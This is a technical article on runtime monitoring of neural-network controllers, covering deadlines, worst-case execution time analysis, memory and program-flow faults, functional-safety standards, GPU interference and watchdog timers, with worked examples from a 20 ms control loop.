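# Runtime monitors and timeouts for neural-network controllers: bounding memory, program flow and response time

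## Control loops, deadlines and what a monitor can watch

A neural controller is a trained neural network whose output sets or directly determines the command that a computer sends to a physical system, such as a motor current, a steering angle or a braking force. Much of the research on the safety of such networks concerns whether the command was right for the situation. But a neural controller is also a program, and it can deliver its command too late, run out of memory, overwrite memory that belongs to another program, or carry out its steps in the wrong order. Any of these failures can do harm even when the network has learned its task perfectly. Runtime monitors are mechanisms that engineers add alongside the running program to catch them.

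Doran and Veljanovska (2024) made the same distinction in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, where they said that safe AI needs both dependable models and dependable execution of those models. Earlier work on certification had concentrated on the models. In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), a working group with members from Airbus, Renault and Thales, largely set implementation aside, but they named predictable end-to-end response times as one of the concerns that implementation raises.

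### The loop

In each cycle of a control loop, sensors measure the state of the physical system (the plant), a computer calculates a command, and actuators carry it out. The next measurement shows the command's effect, so the computer can correct a small error in the next cycle. No single command has to be exactly right, as long as the next cycle runs and starts from a fresh measurement.

The network runs in the middle step of the control loop. In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues distinguish controllers in which a network produces the command directly from those in which it does one task within the control logic, such as perception. This difference has a limited effect on timing. For example, if a network locates the lane in a camera image and a fixed formula turns that location into a steering angle, the formula cannot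 start until the network has finished.

Suppose a control loop runs every 20 ms, or 50 times a second. Sensors deliver a reading at the start of each cycle, and the neural controller usually takes 8 ms to turn it into a command. A backup controller, a simpler program that the engineers trust more, takes only 2 ms. The designers require a command to reach the actuators within 20 ms of the reading, so the network usually finishes with 12 ms to spare. If it runs late, the backup has to start by 18 ms at the latest, and in practice a little earlier because switching takes time. The network can therefore overrun its usual time by at most 10 ms before the system has to switch to the backup.

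### Why a late command can be a wrong command

Suppose this loop damps the vibration of a robot arm that swings from side to side five times a second, so one full swing takes 200 ms. At time zero the sensor measures the arm in the middle of its swing, moving right at top speed. The correct command is a push to the left.

If the leftward push arrives at 8 ms, the arm is still moving right at 97% of its top speed. By 28 ms, when the next command replaces it, the arm has slowed to about 64%, ignoring the effect of the push itself. The push opposes the motion throughout that time, so it damps the swing. If the same command arrives at 60 ms, the arm has already reached the right-hand end of its swing, at 50 ms, and is moving left at 31% of its top speed and accelerating. The push now speeds it up. The network computed the same command in both cases, and the command was correct for the reading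 it received, but by 60 ms the arm had reversed direction.

Delay does harm even before 50 ms. A push that arrives one period late, at 28 ms, still brakes the arm, but only weakly, because by the end of its turn the arm has almost stopped on its own. As the delay grows, the command first loses its effect and then has the opposite effect. Biondi and colleagues give a more serious example, the braking command of a self-driving car, where a late output could be useless or even dangerous.

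A deadline is the latest moment at which a command is still useful or safe. It depends on the physics of the plant, though designers usually set it earlier than the physics requires, as with the 20 ms here. If a deadline is hard, a single miss counts as a system failure. Other deadlines allow an occasional miss. The robot arm's deadline is probably of this second kind, because one lost push reduces damping slightly, while a long run of stale pushes would strengthen the vibration. A sensible requirement for the arm might therefore limit the number of misses in any ten cycles, whereas a requirement for an airbag would allow none.

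At 50 cycles a second, a device with a one-in-a-million chance of missing its deadline in each cycle misses one about every five and a half hours on average. A fleet of a thousand such devices produces a miss every 20 seconds. That may be excellent for a deadline that permits occasional misses, but if the deadline is hard, something else, such as the backup controller, must have the command ready every cycle.

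### Execution time, response time and the worst case

Execution time is the processor or accelerator time that one computation uses. Response time runs from the arrival of an input to the delivery of the command, and so it also takes in waiting and communication:

response time = execution time + waiting + communication

The deadline applies to the response time. If copying the sensor reading takes 1 ms, the network then waits 8 ms while another program uses the accelerator, the network takes 8 ms to compute, and sending the command takes 2 ms, the response time is 19 ms. That is too late for the backup controller to step in if something went wrong in the last moments, even though the network ran at its usual speed.

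AUTOSAR, a partnership of car manufacturers and suppliers, publishes a widely used software architecture for vehicle computers. Its overview of functional safety measures (AUTOSAR, 2024) lists three factors that determine whether a task meets its deadline under a fixed-priority scheduler: the execution times in the system, the time a task loses while lower-priority tasks hold a shared resource or disable interrupts, and how often tasks arrive. The task that misses its deadline is therefore not necessarily the one that caused the delay. For this reason, AUTOSAR's operating system protects timing by giving tasks separate budgets for execution and for locking resources, and by enforcing a minimum interval between activations, rather than relying on deadlines.

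The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a program can take to run on given hardware. Analysis of the program and the hardware can give a proved upper bound, though this may be well above the true WCET. The longest time observed in testing may be below it. A typical time, such as "usually 8 ms", is neither an upper bound nor an observed maximum. Biondi and colleagues point out that most software for running neural networks is designed for good average speed and causes large, unpredictable delays in the worst case, especially when several networks share one platform.

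In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (January 2026) tested whether a network keeps its timing when a second process competes for the same graphics processor. For a baseline, they ran each of six image-recognition networks alone and shortened its time slot until an inference overran. They accepted a slot once three batches of a thousand inferences had finished without an overrun, and called the result the maximum guaranteed inference latency. This procedure is reasonable for comparing isolation techniques, which was their purpose, but it would give only a weak guarantee for a controller. Three thousand inferences cover one minute of the 20 ms loop. If the runs are independent, three thousand successes rule out, at 95% confidence, only overrun rates above roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, the loop would overrun every 20 seconds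 on average.

### Lateness, memory faults and wrong order

Lateness is the easiest of the three failures to picture because a clock is enough to detect it. A watchdog is little more than an independent timer that triggers a reaction unless the program signals it in time.

Memory faults can stay hidden for longer. A network needs working memory for its intermediate results. If an unusually large input makes the program write past the end of that memory, it may overwrite numbers that the backup controller uses. The network's command for that cycle can still be correct and on time. The error appears minutes later, when the backup controller takes over and computes with the corrupted numbers.

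Steps that run in the wrong order are even harder to notice. In each cycle the program should copy in the new reading, run the network, convert the result into actuator units and send it. If a synchronisation error lets the last step run before the network has finished, the actuators receive the command from the previous cycle. That command arrives on time, its value looks normal and no memory is damaged, but it is based on a reading 20 ms older than it should be. Program-flow monitoring is designed to catch such failures by checking at run time that the steps occur in a permitted order.

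Vehicle engineers deal with much of this under the name "freedom from interference", a term from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), a white paper from a vendor of embedded-software tools, explains the term through cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail. An element is free from interference by a second element if no failure of the second can cause the first to fail. The standard lists three types of interference: timing and execution, memory, and exchange of information.

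Separation matters in vehicle software because some parts are more important than others. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D. AUTOSAR explains that when one computer runs software of different levels, developers must either build all of it to the highest level present or ensure that the lower-rated parts cannot interfere with the higher-rated ones. Building a large neural network and the libraries that run it to the highest level is rarely attractive. The second option leaves the network at a lower level, but safety then depends on keeping it separate from higher-rated software such as the backup controller.

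AUTOSAR also reproduces the standard's examples of what can go wrong. The memory examples are corrupted content, reading or writing memory allocated to another element, inconsistent data (for instance when an update happens during a read), and overflow or underflow of the stack, which holds a program's temporary data. The timing and execution examples are blocked execution, deadlocks, livelocks (programs that keep running without making progress), wrong allocation of execution time and faulty synchronisation. Corrupted or lost messages fall under the exchange of information, and AUTOSAR handles them with separate communication checks.

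The fit with the three failures of a neural controller is close but not exact, because freedom from interference concerns harm that one element does to another. A network that exceeds its 18 ms limit and then releases the processor has failed to deliver its command on time, but it hasn't interfered with the backup controller, which can still run. If the network keeps the processor, the failure is worse because the backup controller can't run either.

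### What the standards require of monitoring

ISO 26262 derives from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety in electrical and programmable systems. IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state for a specific hazardous event. A timeout that hands control to a backup controller before an arm hits someone fits that definition. The monitor is therefore a safety-related component itself, and if its quality is in doubt, it cannot make up for a network whose quality is also in doubt. AUTOSAR requires developers to build and integrate its own mechanisms as safety-related components.

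Neither standard was written with neural networks in mind. The first general guidance on them came in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469. As a technical report, it informs developers but does not bind them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. It cites the 2010 version of IEC 61508 and offers designers three architectures, any one of which may suffice: a backup function built without AI, a supervisor that confines the network to a safe range of actions, or several networks that vote. A monitor's developer should consider which faults it detects, how those faults show at run time, how well the monitor performs, and what intervention follows.

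The report's section on detection covers abnormal inputs, outputs and internal states of the network, but not lateness. This omission matters less than it seems, because timing, memory and order of execution depend mostly on the ordinary program libraries that run the network and the operating system beneath them, for which engineers already have tools. The report separates these layers of an AI component from the trained model. Developers can use IEC 61508's existing software rules to review the libraries, whereas the model usually needs additional methods or has no adequate ones yet.

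ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses unsafe behaviour caused by three kinds of fault in AI elements: output insufficiencies, such as a network misjudging a curve; systematic errors, such as a scheduling mistake that makes the network late; and random hardware errors, such as a memory cell flipping. A draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 includes a clause on architectural and development measures, with examples.

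Several of these documents are about to change:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | The 2018 edition of part 9, which covers the coexistence of elements, has stood at "to be revised" since July 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Current since January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation under the same title as TR 5469; comments on the draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition of December 2024; "to be revised" since 10 February 2026 |

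The entries for ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 still list the existing texts as published, so "to be revised" does not mean withdrawn. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Safety Overview* (November 2025) still uses the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. The new specification, TS 22440, may matter most for monitors. Its first part will contain requirements, including some for non-AI safety functions that guard an AI system, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body. ISO/IEC plans the third part as a collection of examples.

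### Monitoring execution and monitoring output

An execution monitor compares a time with a limit, an address with a permitted region, or a sequence of steps with a permitted sequence. None of these checks depends on what the right command would have been. An output monitor checks the command itself, for example by comparing it with a range or by predicting how the plant would move if the actuators carried it out. Biondi and colleagues combine both kinds in one component of their architecture, a functional monitor that checks whether a network's command may endanger the plant and also contains a watchdog for late or missing commands. They expect that checking whether commands are dangerous will probably be the hardest part of the whole design. The watchdog mainly needs a time limit, which they propose to take from the timing guarantees of the software that runs the networks.

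In the 20 ms loop the two kinds of monitor catch different things:

| What happens in the cycle | Execution monitors | Output monitor with a range check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct command, ready at 27 ms | Timeout catches it | Finds nothing wrong with the value |
| Command far outside the permitted range, ready at 8 ms | Find nothing | Catches it |
| Last cycle's command goes out again at 8 ms | Program-flow check catches it | Passes it if the old value is in range |
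| Good command, but the network has overwritten the backup controller's data | Memory guard catches it | Finds nothing |
| Wrong command within the permitted range, ready at 8 ms | Find nothing | Passes it |

Timing supervision cannot help with the case in the last row, which only a better output monitor, one with some model of the plant, can address. The first row shows why even a good output monitor does not make timeouts unnecessary, since there is no output to judge until a command arrives.

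An output monitor also takes time to run. If it needs 1 ms to check a command and the backup controller needs 2 ms to replace a rejected one, the network's command must be ready by 17 ms instead of 18. If the check hangs, only an execution monitor will detect it.

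## How long a network takes to compute, and how that time is bounded

A timeout for the 20 ms loop has to be longer than the network can take when working correctly, and shorter than the 18 ms at which the backup controller must start. The network usually takes 8 ms, but the designer has to know the longest it can take. This should be easy to work out for the simplest networks, because the amount of arithmetic hardly depends on the input.

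A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Once the designer has chosen the number of neurons and training has set the weights, the program performs the same number of multiplications for every sensor reading.

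### Counting the operations

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, timed a controller of this kind, which steers one small spacecraft around another to inspect it. The network has 11 inputs, such as position, velocity and the angle of the Sun, then two layers of 256 neurons each, and 6 outputs. Every connection between two neurons costs one multiplication:

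11 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 6 = 69,888

The program also adds 518 biases and evaluates the activation function, here the hyperbolic tangent, 512 times. A second version of the controller has 6 inputs, so it needs 1,280 fewer multiplications, a reduction of just under 2%. On the same processor it typically took 0.0240 ms, about 3% less than the first version's 0.0247 ms.

Convolutional networks, which process images, apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the image. They perform far more multiplications than they have weights, but the image size and layer sizes still fix this number. Running time also depends on how long each operation takes and how much work the program does outside the network.

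### What makes the time vary

Floating-point arithmetic is one reason a network's computing time can vary. A floating-point number consists of a string of digits and an exponent. Small processors often lack hardware for floating-point arithmetic and call a library routine instead. The routine shifts digits until they line up, then shifts the result back into standard form, and how many shifts it needs depends on the values. Fixed-point arithmetic avoids this by storing each value as an integer with an agreed position for the binary point, so the processor can use ordinary integer instructions. Fixed-point numbers have a narrower range and coarser precision, so the engineer has to check that the network still gives acceptable commands.

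Some programs save time by skipping multiplications by zero. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative value with zero, and a product with zero adds nothing to the next layer's sums. If half the values in a layer are zero, the program can skip about half of the next layer's multiplications. But an input that leaves every neuron active still needs every multiplication, plus the tests for zero, so skipping slightly lengthens the worst-case time even though it shortens the average.

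Early exits have the same effect. A network with an early exit has an extra output partway through and stops there if that output is confident enough. In the 20 ms loop, such a network might finish easy images in 3 ms and hard ones in 8.5 ms, where the extra half millisecond comes from checking exits it did not take. A timeout set from the average time would stop the network before it finished the hard images, which may well come from the situations where the command matters most.

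The time needed to process a network's output can vary more than the time needed to run the network. An object detector produces candidate regions, and ordinary code then sorts them, removes duplicates and converts their coordinates. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, measured this post-processing time on embedded Nvidia boards. For four of the five detectors, its correlation with the number of detected objects was 0.91 or higher, and for two of them it was 0.98. The exception was YOLOv3, which produces a fixed number of candidates for every image and had a correlation of 0.43.

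Run times varied most for lane detectors. LaneNet took 82 ms on average and less than 160 ms in over 95% of cases, but its slowest run took about 340 ms. When the researchers added artificial rain to the images, the average time of another lane detector, PINet, fell from 229 ms in dry conditions to 190 ms in the heaviest rain, because the network found fewer candidate lanes. A shorter run time can therefore be a sign of poorer visibility. Newer boards and networks have made these absolute times obsolete, but run time still varies with the number of detections wherever code loops over them.

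Language models, and some robot controllers built from them, produce their output one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text or a code for part of a movement. Each token requires another pass through the network. If a model needs 4 ms to read the input and 0.5 ms for each token, eight tokens take 8 ms, but forty take 24 ms and miss the deadline. The time stays nearly fixed if the controller always produces the same number of tokens for one movement, but if it first writes out a chain of reasoning, the time has no bound until someone limits the length. The number of detections needs a limit for the same reason, and attackers can look for inputs that increase the number of tokens or detections.

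Just-in-time compilation slows the first run because the software must translate the network into machine instructions, which later runs reuse. Running the network a few times before the control loop starts keeps this delay out of the loop, as long as nothing triggers another translation later. Allocating memory during a run can also take an unpredictable amount of time.

Finally, the same instruction can take different times depending on where its data are. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The spacecraft controller's weights fill about 280 kilobytes at four bytes each. If they are still in the cache from the previous control cycle, the processor reads each one within a few clock cycles. If another program has displaced them, the processor must fetch them from main memory, which may take ten times as long or more. The network can therefore take longer in one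 control cycle than in the next, even with identical sensor readings.

### Static timing analysis

Static timing analysis computes an upper bound on a program's execution time without running it. It combines the program's possible paths, a limit on the number of iterations of each loop and a model of the processor.

The analysis starts from the compiled program, because the processor executes machine instructions, not source code. A tool divides the instructions into basic blocks, which are sequences that always run from start to end without branching. It then builds a control-flow graph, with an arrow from each block to every block that can follow it. *A framework to experiment optimizations for real-time and embedded software* (2010) describes how OTAWA, a research library for WCET analysis, builds this graph from a binary file and lets other tools attach information to its blocks and arrows.

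Next, the tool needs the largest number of times that each loop can run. For a network with fixed layer sizes these limits are constants: in the spacecraft controller the innermost loop, which multiplies a value by a weight and adds the product to the sum, runs exactly 69,888 times. The processor model then supplies the largest number of clock cycles that each block can take. The bound is the cost of the most expensive path that the graph and the loop limits allow:

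WCET ≤ maximum over permitted paths of (c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + cₖnₖ)

Here cᵢ is the maximum number of cycles block i can take, and nᵢ is the number of times the path passes through it. Where the program branches, the tool uses the slower branch.

Suppose the inner loop takes at most 10 cycles per iteration, and each of the 518 neurons adds at most 200 cycles for its bias, activation function and surrounding code. The bound is then 698,880 + 103,600 = 802,480 cycles, or 8.0 ms on a 100 MHz processor, which would fit easily within the 20 ms loop.

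The 10 cycles, however, include reading a weight from memory. If the tool cannot prove that the weight will be in the cache, it must assume a fetch from main memory. At 30 cycles instead of 10, the bound becomes 2,200,240 cycles, or 22.0 ms. The program may still finish in 8 ms every time, but the engineer can no longer prove that it meets the 18 ms limit, and would need a faster processor, a smaller network or a cache that is easier to analyse.

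Adding up the worst cases of the blocks also assumes that a delay in one block cannot save time elsewhere, and that a gain cannot cause a larger delay later. Some fast processors break this assumption. When a processor reorders instructions, data that arrives early may let an unimportant instruction start first and occupy a unit that a more urgent one needs, so the whole program finishes later. Engineers call this a timing anomaly. A processor without such effects is timing-compositional, meaning a tool can safely combine separate worst cases into one bound.

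This procedure fails at the start for most software that runs networks. An interpreter such as Python's puts a second program between the network and the processor. A general library reads the network's structure from a file when it starts, so the loop limits are in that file, and a tool that examines the library's code cannot find them.

### From trained network to analysable code

In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) removed these obstacles by generating new code for each network. Their tool, Keras2C, converts a network trained in Keras, a popular deep-learning library, into a C program that can run only that network. Every loop has a constant limit, and the program needs no operating system. They compiled it for a single-core, 50 MHz version of Patmos, a research processor designed for timing analysis.

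The main example was a model racing car that steers by laser scanner around a track 20 m long and 10 m wide. Its controller has 24,320 connections and must issue a command every 100 ms. At its top speed of 2.4 metres a second, the car travels 24 cm in that time. One late command causes a small error, but a series of them may cause a crash. With fixed-point arithmetic, the analysis bounded the network's computation time at 82.83 ms. This leaves about 17 ms for everything else between the scan and the steering command.

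With floating-point arithmetic, the tool returned 3,235 ms, about 39 times as much. Pearce and colleagues explain that floating-point execution times are hard to predict, which made the analysis inaccurate, so they could not guarantee the 100 ms deadline. The car would not necessarily have had to wait three seconds for a command.

The fixed-point bound of 82.83 ms allows about 170 clock cycles for each connection, and it would be more than four times as long as the 20 ms loop. Patmos would have to run at about 230 MHz to reduce the bound to 18 ms, assuming that the memory kept up. For LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 60,000 parameters, the fixed-point bound was 752 ms.

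To see what predictability costs in ordinary use, Pearce and colleagues also ran the networks a million times on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer, and compared their code with TensorFlow Lite, a widely used library for small devices:

| Network | Average, TensorFlow Lite | Average, Keras2C | Longest, TensorFlow Lite | Longest, Keras2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (9 connections) | 0.027 ms | 0.0023 ms | 15.10 ms | 0.06 ms |
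| Racing car (24,320 connections) | 0.096 ms | 0.98 ms | 2.27 ms | 1.40 ms |

On the larger network, TensorFlow Lite was ten times faster on average, but its slowest run was the longer of the two. On the tiny XOR network, its slowest run took more than 500 times its average, so the average can be a poor guide to the longest time. The paper lists the longest times as worst-case execution times (WCETs), but they are only the longest observed, and they exclude TensorFlow Lite's first 100 runs, which were much slower.

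The work grew out of an earlier attempt by some of the same researchers to write networks in Esterel, a synchronous language. A synchronous program runs in steps, and in each step it reads its inputs, computes and delivers its outputs before the next step begins. A control loop works the same way, so a bound on the time for one step is also a bound on the time for one cycle of the loop. Keras2C follows the same principle without using Esterel. This lowered the bound for the XOR network from 0.82 ms to 0.1 ms, a difference that Pearce and colleagues attribute to overhead from the Esterel compiler.

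*A Compositional Approach Using Keras for Neural Networks in Real-Time Systems*, by Yang, Roop and colleagues, extended the method to several networks that exchange results within one step. Their tool translates these compositions into C module by module. On their benchmarks, the WCET was on average 64.06% lower than with Esterel, and the longest measured time was 62.08% lower than with TensorFlow Lite. Neither figure shows how close the bounds are to the true worst case.

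Later work extends the approach to larger networks and multiple cores. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) work on ACETONE, a tool for aircraft software. They say aircraft manufacturers are not yet ready to install dedicated accelerators. ACETONE generates C code for each layer, and OTAWA bounds each layer's execution time separately. The new version distributes the layers over several cores, which pass results through shared memory. A core that needs another core's result waits in a loop until a flag changes, and nothing in its own code limits that wait. At each point where cores synchronize, the analysis therefore uses the latest time at which any of them could arrive and continues from that time.

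For a network modelled on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the layer bounds added up to 29.0 billion cycles on one core. Using four cores reduced this by only 8%, to 26.8 billion, because two early layers that the schedule could not split account for 83% of the total. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the bound fell by 46%. At a billion cycles a second, the four-core bound is 26.8 seconds.

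The bound is also for a different chip, because OTAWA had no model of the processor the researchers wanted to use and they analysed the code for a simpler one. They left delays from cores competing for memory to be covered by a safety margin. When they ran the program on the real four-core chip, reading the input was much slower because all four cores did it at once, and one later layer took far longer than usual in one of ten measurements. The margin would have to cover both effects, but the paper does not derive how large it should be.

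### Processors built for predictable timing

Competition for memory is hard to analyse, but a designer can remove it from the hardware. Many earlier predictable multi-core processors give each core fixed time slots on the shared connection to memory. No core can then delay another, but a slot goes unused when its core has nothing to fetch.

Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker (2024), in *Work-in-Progress*, proposed running the network on a fixed timetable. Each core computes only on its own local memory, and a separate management core copies data in and out at times that a compiler sets in advance. The compiler splits the network into subtasks small enough for the local memories and sets their starting times using bounds from a worst-case execution time (WCET) tool. It then schedules the data transfers between subtasks, one at a time, each with its own worst-case duration. The end of the timetable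 is the upper bound on the whole network's computation time.

The method relies on the fixed sequence of operations in an ordinary feedforward network. If the network has early exits or the program skips zeros, the compiler cannot determine in advance which data the cores will need. It then has to make further assumptions, presumably that the network takes no early exit and the program skips no zeros.

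A year later, Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025), in *MultiVic*, built the design on a reprogrammable chip with 2, 4, 8 or 16 cores and timed the multiplication of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. The times varied very little over 100 runs, and the variation came from the external memory, the only component whose access time is not constant. The eight-core version was the fastest, at about 4.33 seconds. The 16-core version needed fewer clock cycles but took 4.65 seconds because its crowded wiring forced a lower clock rate.

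The multiplication involves 1,024³ products, or about 1.07 billion, so the eight-core version computed roughly 250 million a second. At that rate, the 18 ms available in the 20 ms loop would allow about 4.5 million products. The spacecraft controller would fit easily. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier and one of the 2024 design's targets, needs about four billion products and would take some 16 seconds. A chip manufactured for the purpose would run faster than a reprogrammable one, but it would have to be about 900 times faster to run ResNet-50 in the time available.

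Kirschner and colleagues have not yet published a bound on how long a complete network takes to run on this processor. They programmed the test by hand because the compiler that would produce the timetable was still future work. They saw little variation in timing, but that is a measurement, not a bound. They base their claim of predictability on the design, in which no two cores share a memory and each core is free of timing anomalies. This is a stronger argument than a hundred runs with similar times, but a controller's designer would still need a bound for the complete network.

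### What ten thousand runs show

For most hardware in use there is no adequate processor model, and engineers measure instead. Dunlap and colleagues did so for the spacecraft controller on the Unibap iX10, a processor that tolerates some radiation. They ran the network in 10,000 states that satisfied the mission's safety rules and in 10,000 that might not:

| States | Median | Longest of 10,000 | Run with compilation |
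|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.0246 ms | 0.115 ms | 0.791 ms |
| Possibly unsafe | 0.0248 ms | 0.156 ms | 0.120 ms |

A timeout below the longest observed time would stop some normal runs, and one just above it may do so too, because the true WCET can be longer. The slowest run in the second set took 36% longer than the slowest in the first, although the network and the number of operations were the same. A timeout of 0.12 ms, chosen after measuring only the safe states, would therefore have been too low.

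Whether training included a state affects how good the network's command is, but the program performs the same 69,888 multiplications either way. This makes it hard to accept Dunlap and colleagues' suggestion that the network ran slightly faster on safe states because unsafe ones were less likely to match its training. Small differences in the activation function's running time or in the processor's other activity are more plausible causes.

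The run that included compilation took up to 32 times the median, and the researchers rightly listed it separately. Leaving it out of the maximum is reasonable only if the controller always completes such a run before its first real command, including after a restart in flight.

Ten thousand runs cover only 200 seconds of the 20 ms loop, so a delay that occurs once an hour would have about a 5% chance of appearing among them. Statistical methods can use such a sample to estimate how often longer times occur, but only if the runs match the conditions the controller will meet in service, including the other programs running, the chip's temperature and its clock speed. In this case the practical risk is small, since even 0.79 ms is only about 4% of 18 ms.

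The safety filter that checked the network's commands was a bigger problem. It solves an optimisation problem to find the nearest safe command. One version solves a simple form of the problem and took a median of 0.12 ms and a maximum of 0.40 ms. Another uses a general solver that keeps searching until the answer is accurate enough. Nothing limits the number of steps, so adding this filter makes the controller's response time unpredictable even if the network's is predictable. In one configuration the median was 8.4 ms, but at least one run was stopped at the 60-second time limit. Dunlap and colleagues expect that a better solver would greatly reduce these times.

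### Interference on shared hardware

A test on an otherwise idle machine leaves out the delays that other programs cause. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran an image classifier on the main processor of a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin Nano Super, first alone and then beside programs that loaded the processor, memory, disk and wireless links. The classifier's mean time rose from 14.5 ms to 104 ms, and 1% of the runs took 165 ms or more. Its outputs did not change, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the slowdown.

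The same classifier on the computer's graphics processor (GPU) stayed below 11 ms. The two results are not directly comparable, as Swami acknowledges, because the runs used different software and numerical precision. The experiment also did not use a real-time operating system, which might have protected the network on the main processor by giving it priority. Still, the experiment shows that the same network on the same chip can become seven times slower with no change in its input.

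Moving a network to the GPU helps only while the network has the GPU to itself. A GPU contains many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, and one network often leaves some of them idle, so engineers are tempted to run several networks at once. Martín and colleagues tested three Nvidia technologies for doing this. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run side by side but does not separate them. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) physically divides the chip, including its memory, but only certain larger GPUs support it. Green Contexts reserve multiprocessors for a program but leave the memory shared.

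A partition has fewer multiprocessors than the whole GPU, so separation can slow the network down before any other program starts. Martín and colleagues also ran their search for the shortest workable time slot inside the partitions. The results for four of their six networks, in milliseconds per image, are:

| Network | A100, whole GPU | A100, MIG partition | Jetson Orin Nano, whole GPU | Jetson Orin Nano, half with Green Contexts |
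|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| ResNet18 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 14.3 |
| ViT B 16 | 10.5 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 27.8 |
| ConvNeXt Base | 16.4 | 18.5 | 17.2 | 28.6 |

ResNet18 would fit the 20 ms loop in every column. ConvNeXt Base would meet the 18 ms limit on a whole GPU, with little to spare, but not in either partition.

To test the separation, the researchers ran one network at its highest rate, gradually raised the rate of a second copy in another process, and counted how often the first overran. MIG gave the strongest separation of the three. On the A100, a data-centre GPU, it kept overruns close to zero for medium-sized networks, but some appeared with the largest networks when the second process ran fast.

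On the Jetson Orin Nano, Green Contexts did much worse than expected. The two networks had separate multiprocessors but shared a power supply. Together they drew about 20 watts, the most the board allows in its highest-power mode, and the GPU's clock suddenly dropped to about half its maximum. When Martín and colleagues repeated the test on a larger board with the same number of multiprocessors per network and enough power, most of the overruns disappeared. In the 20 ms loop, halving the clock would lengthen an 8 ms computation to roughly 16 ms, and a network that normally took 10 ms would miss its limit. A bound proved in clock cycles would still hold, but converting it to milliseconds at the normal clock speed would give the wrong time.

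Swami ran up to four additional networks on the GPU of a closely related board and found no slowdown. The most likely explanation is that Swami's classifier handled only ten images a second, about a tenth of what the GPU could manage, while Martín and colleagues ran theirs at the limit. A designer should test near the highest combined load the finished system can reach.

Power aside, programs on separate multiprocessors still compete for memory. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PairSight*, studied this competition for individual network operations. They compared the time of each operation beside a second task with its time alone on the same multiprocessors, so that the ratio shows only the effect of sharing. Operations that mostly calculate barely slowed down. Among those that mostly move data, the slowdown of a single operation ranged from negligible to more than twofold, depending on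 what ran beside it. They describe the time of an operation approximately as

T ≈ T_compute + N_miss × (L_base + Q_shared)

where N_miss is the number of accesses to the shared memory path, L_base is the delay of one access when nothing else is using that path, and Q_shared is the extra queueing that the other task causes. Suppose that the 8 ms network spends 5 ms calculating and 3 ms waiting for memory. If another program triples the delay of each access, the waiting grows to 9 ms and the total to 14 ms, although the network does exactly the same work.

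MIG divides the memory as well, but a calculation that assumes partitions do not interfere with each other still needs to be tested. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives an example from a newer generation of Nvidia chips. The expected speed-up was 1.43 times if two partitions did not interfere, but it was only 1.02 times when both ran at the same time. The researchers could not switch on MIG itself and had to imitate it, so their result does not measure how well MIG works on these chips.

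Liu, Fu and colleagues also trained a model to predict how much two tasks will slow down when they share a GPU, before they start. For the higher-priority task, its predictions differed from the measured time by 4.3% on average, and about one in ten was off by more than 10%. The average error rose to 30% for language models not seen in training, and fell to 13.5% with 100 new measurements. The predictions are useful for deciding which programs should share a GPU, but they are not reliable enough for a hard deadline, because some errors exceed 10% even on familiar networks and the model gives no limit on how large an error can be.

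## Watchdogs and fixed timeouts

For much of the hardware that runs neural networks, nobody can prove a useful bound on the execution time, and even a proved bound stops holding if the chip develops a fault. A controller therefore needs a limit on how long it waits for a command, and something that acts when the limit passes. A watchdog provides both, resetting the computer or triggering a switch to the backup controller if the program does not report in time.

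### Timers that wait for a signal

The simplest watchdog is a hardware counter that counts down from a fixed value. The program repeatedly restarts the count from that value, and if the count reaches zero, the hardware resets the processor. CentOS's *About external watchdogs* describes a Linux example in which an application operates the i6300esb timer through a kernel driver.

In the 20 ms loop, a watchdog with a limit of 100 ms would detect a program that stops permanently, for instance because it is waiting for an accelerator that never responds. It would not detect a single command that took 27 ms, because the next signal would still arrive well within the limit.

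A watchdog can even miss a network that has hung completely. Programmers sometimes send the signal from a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest, because it is easy to produce a regular signal there. When the network hangs, this heartbeat thread keeps signalling the watchdog every 20 ms while the actuators hold an old command. Sending the signal from the code that runs after the network has delivered its result prevents this, because the watchdog then receives a signal only when there is a new command.

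According to the Android Open Source Project's *Health monitoring*, the health report in Android's vehicle software has one field for whether all the services that should be running are alive and another for whether the monitored services are healthy and send their heartbeats on time. If a separate thread sends the heartbeats, both fields could still show no fault while the neural network hangs.

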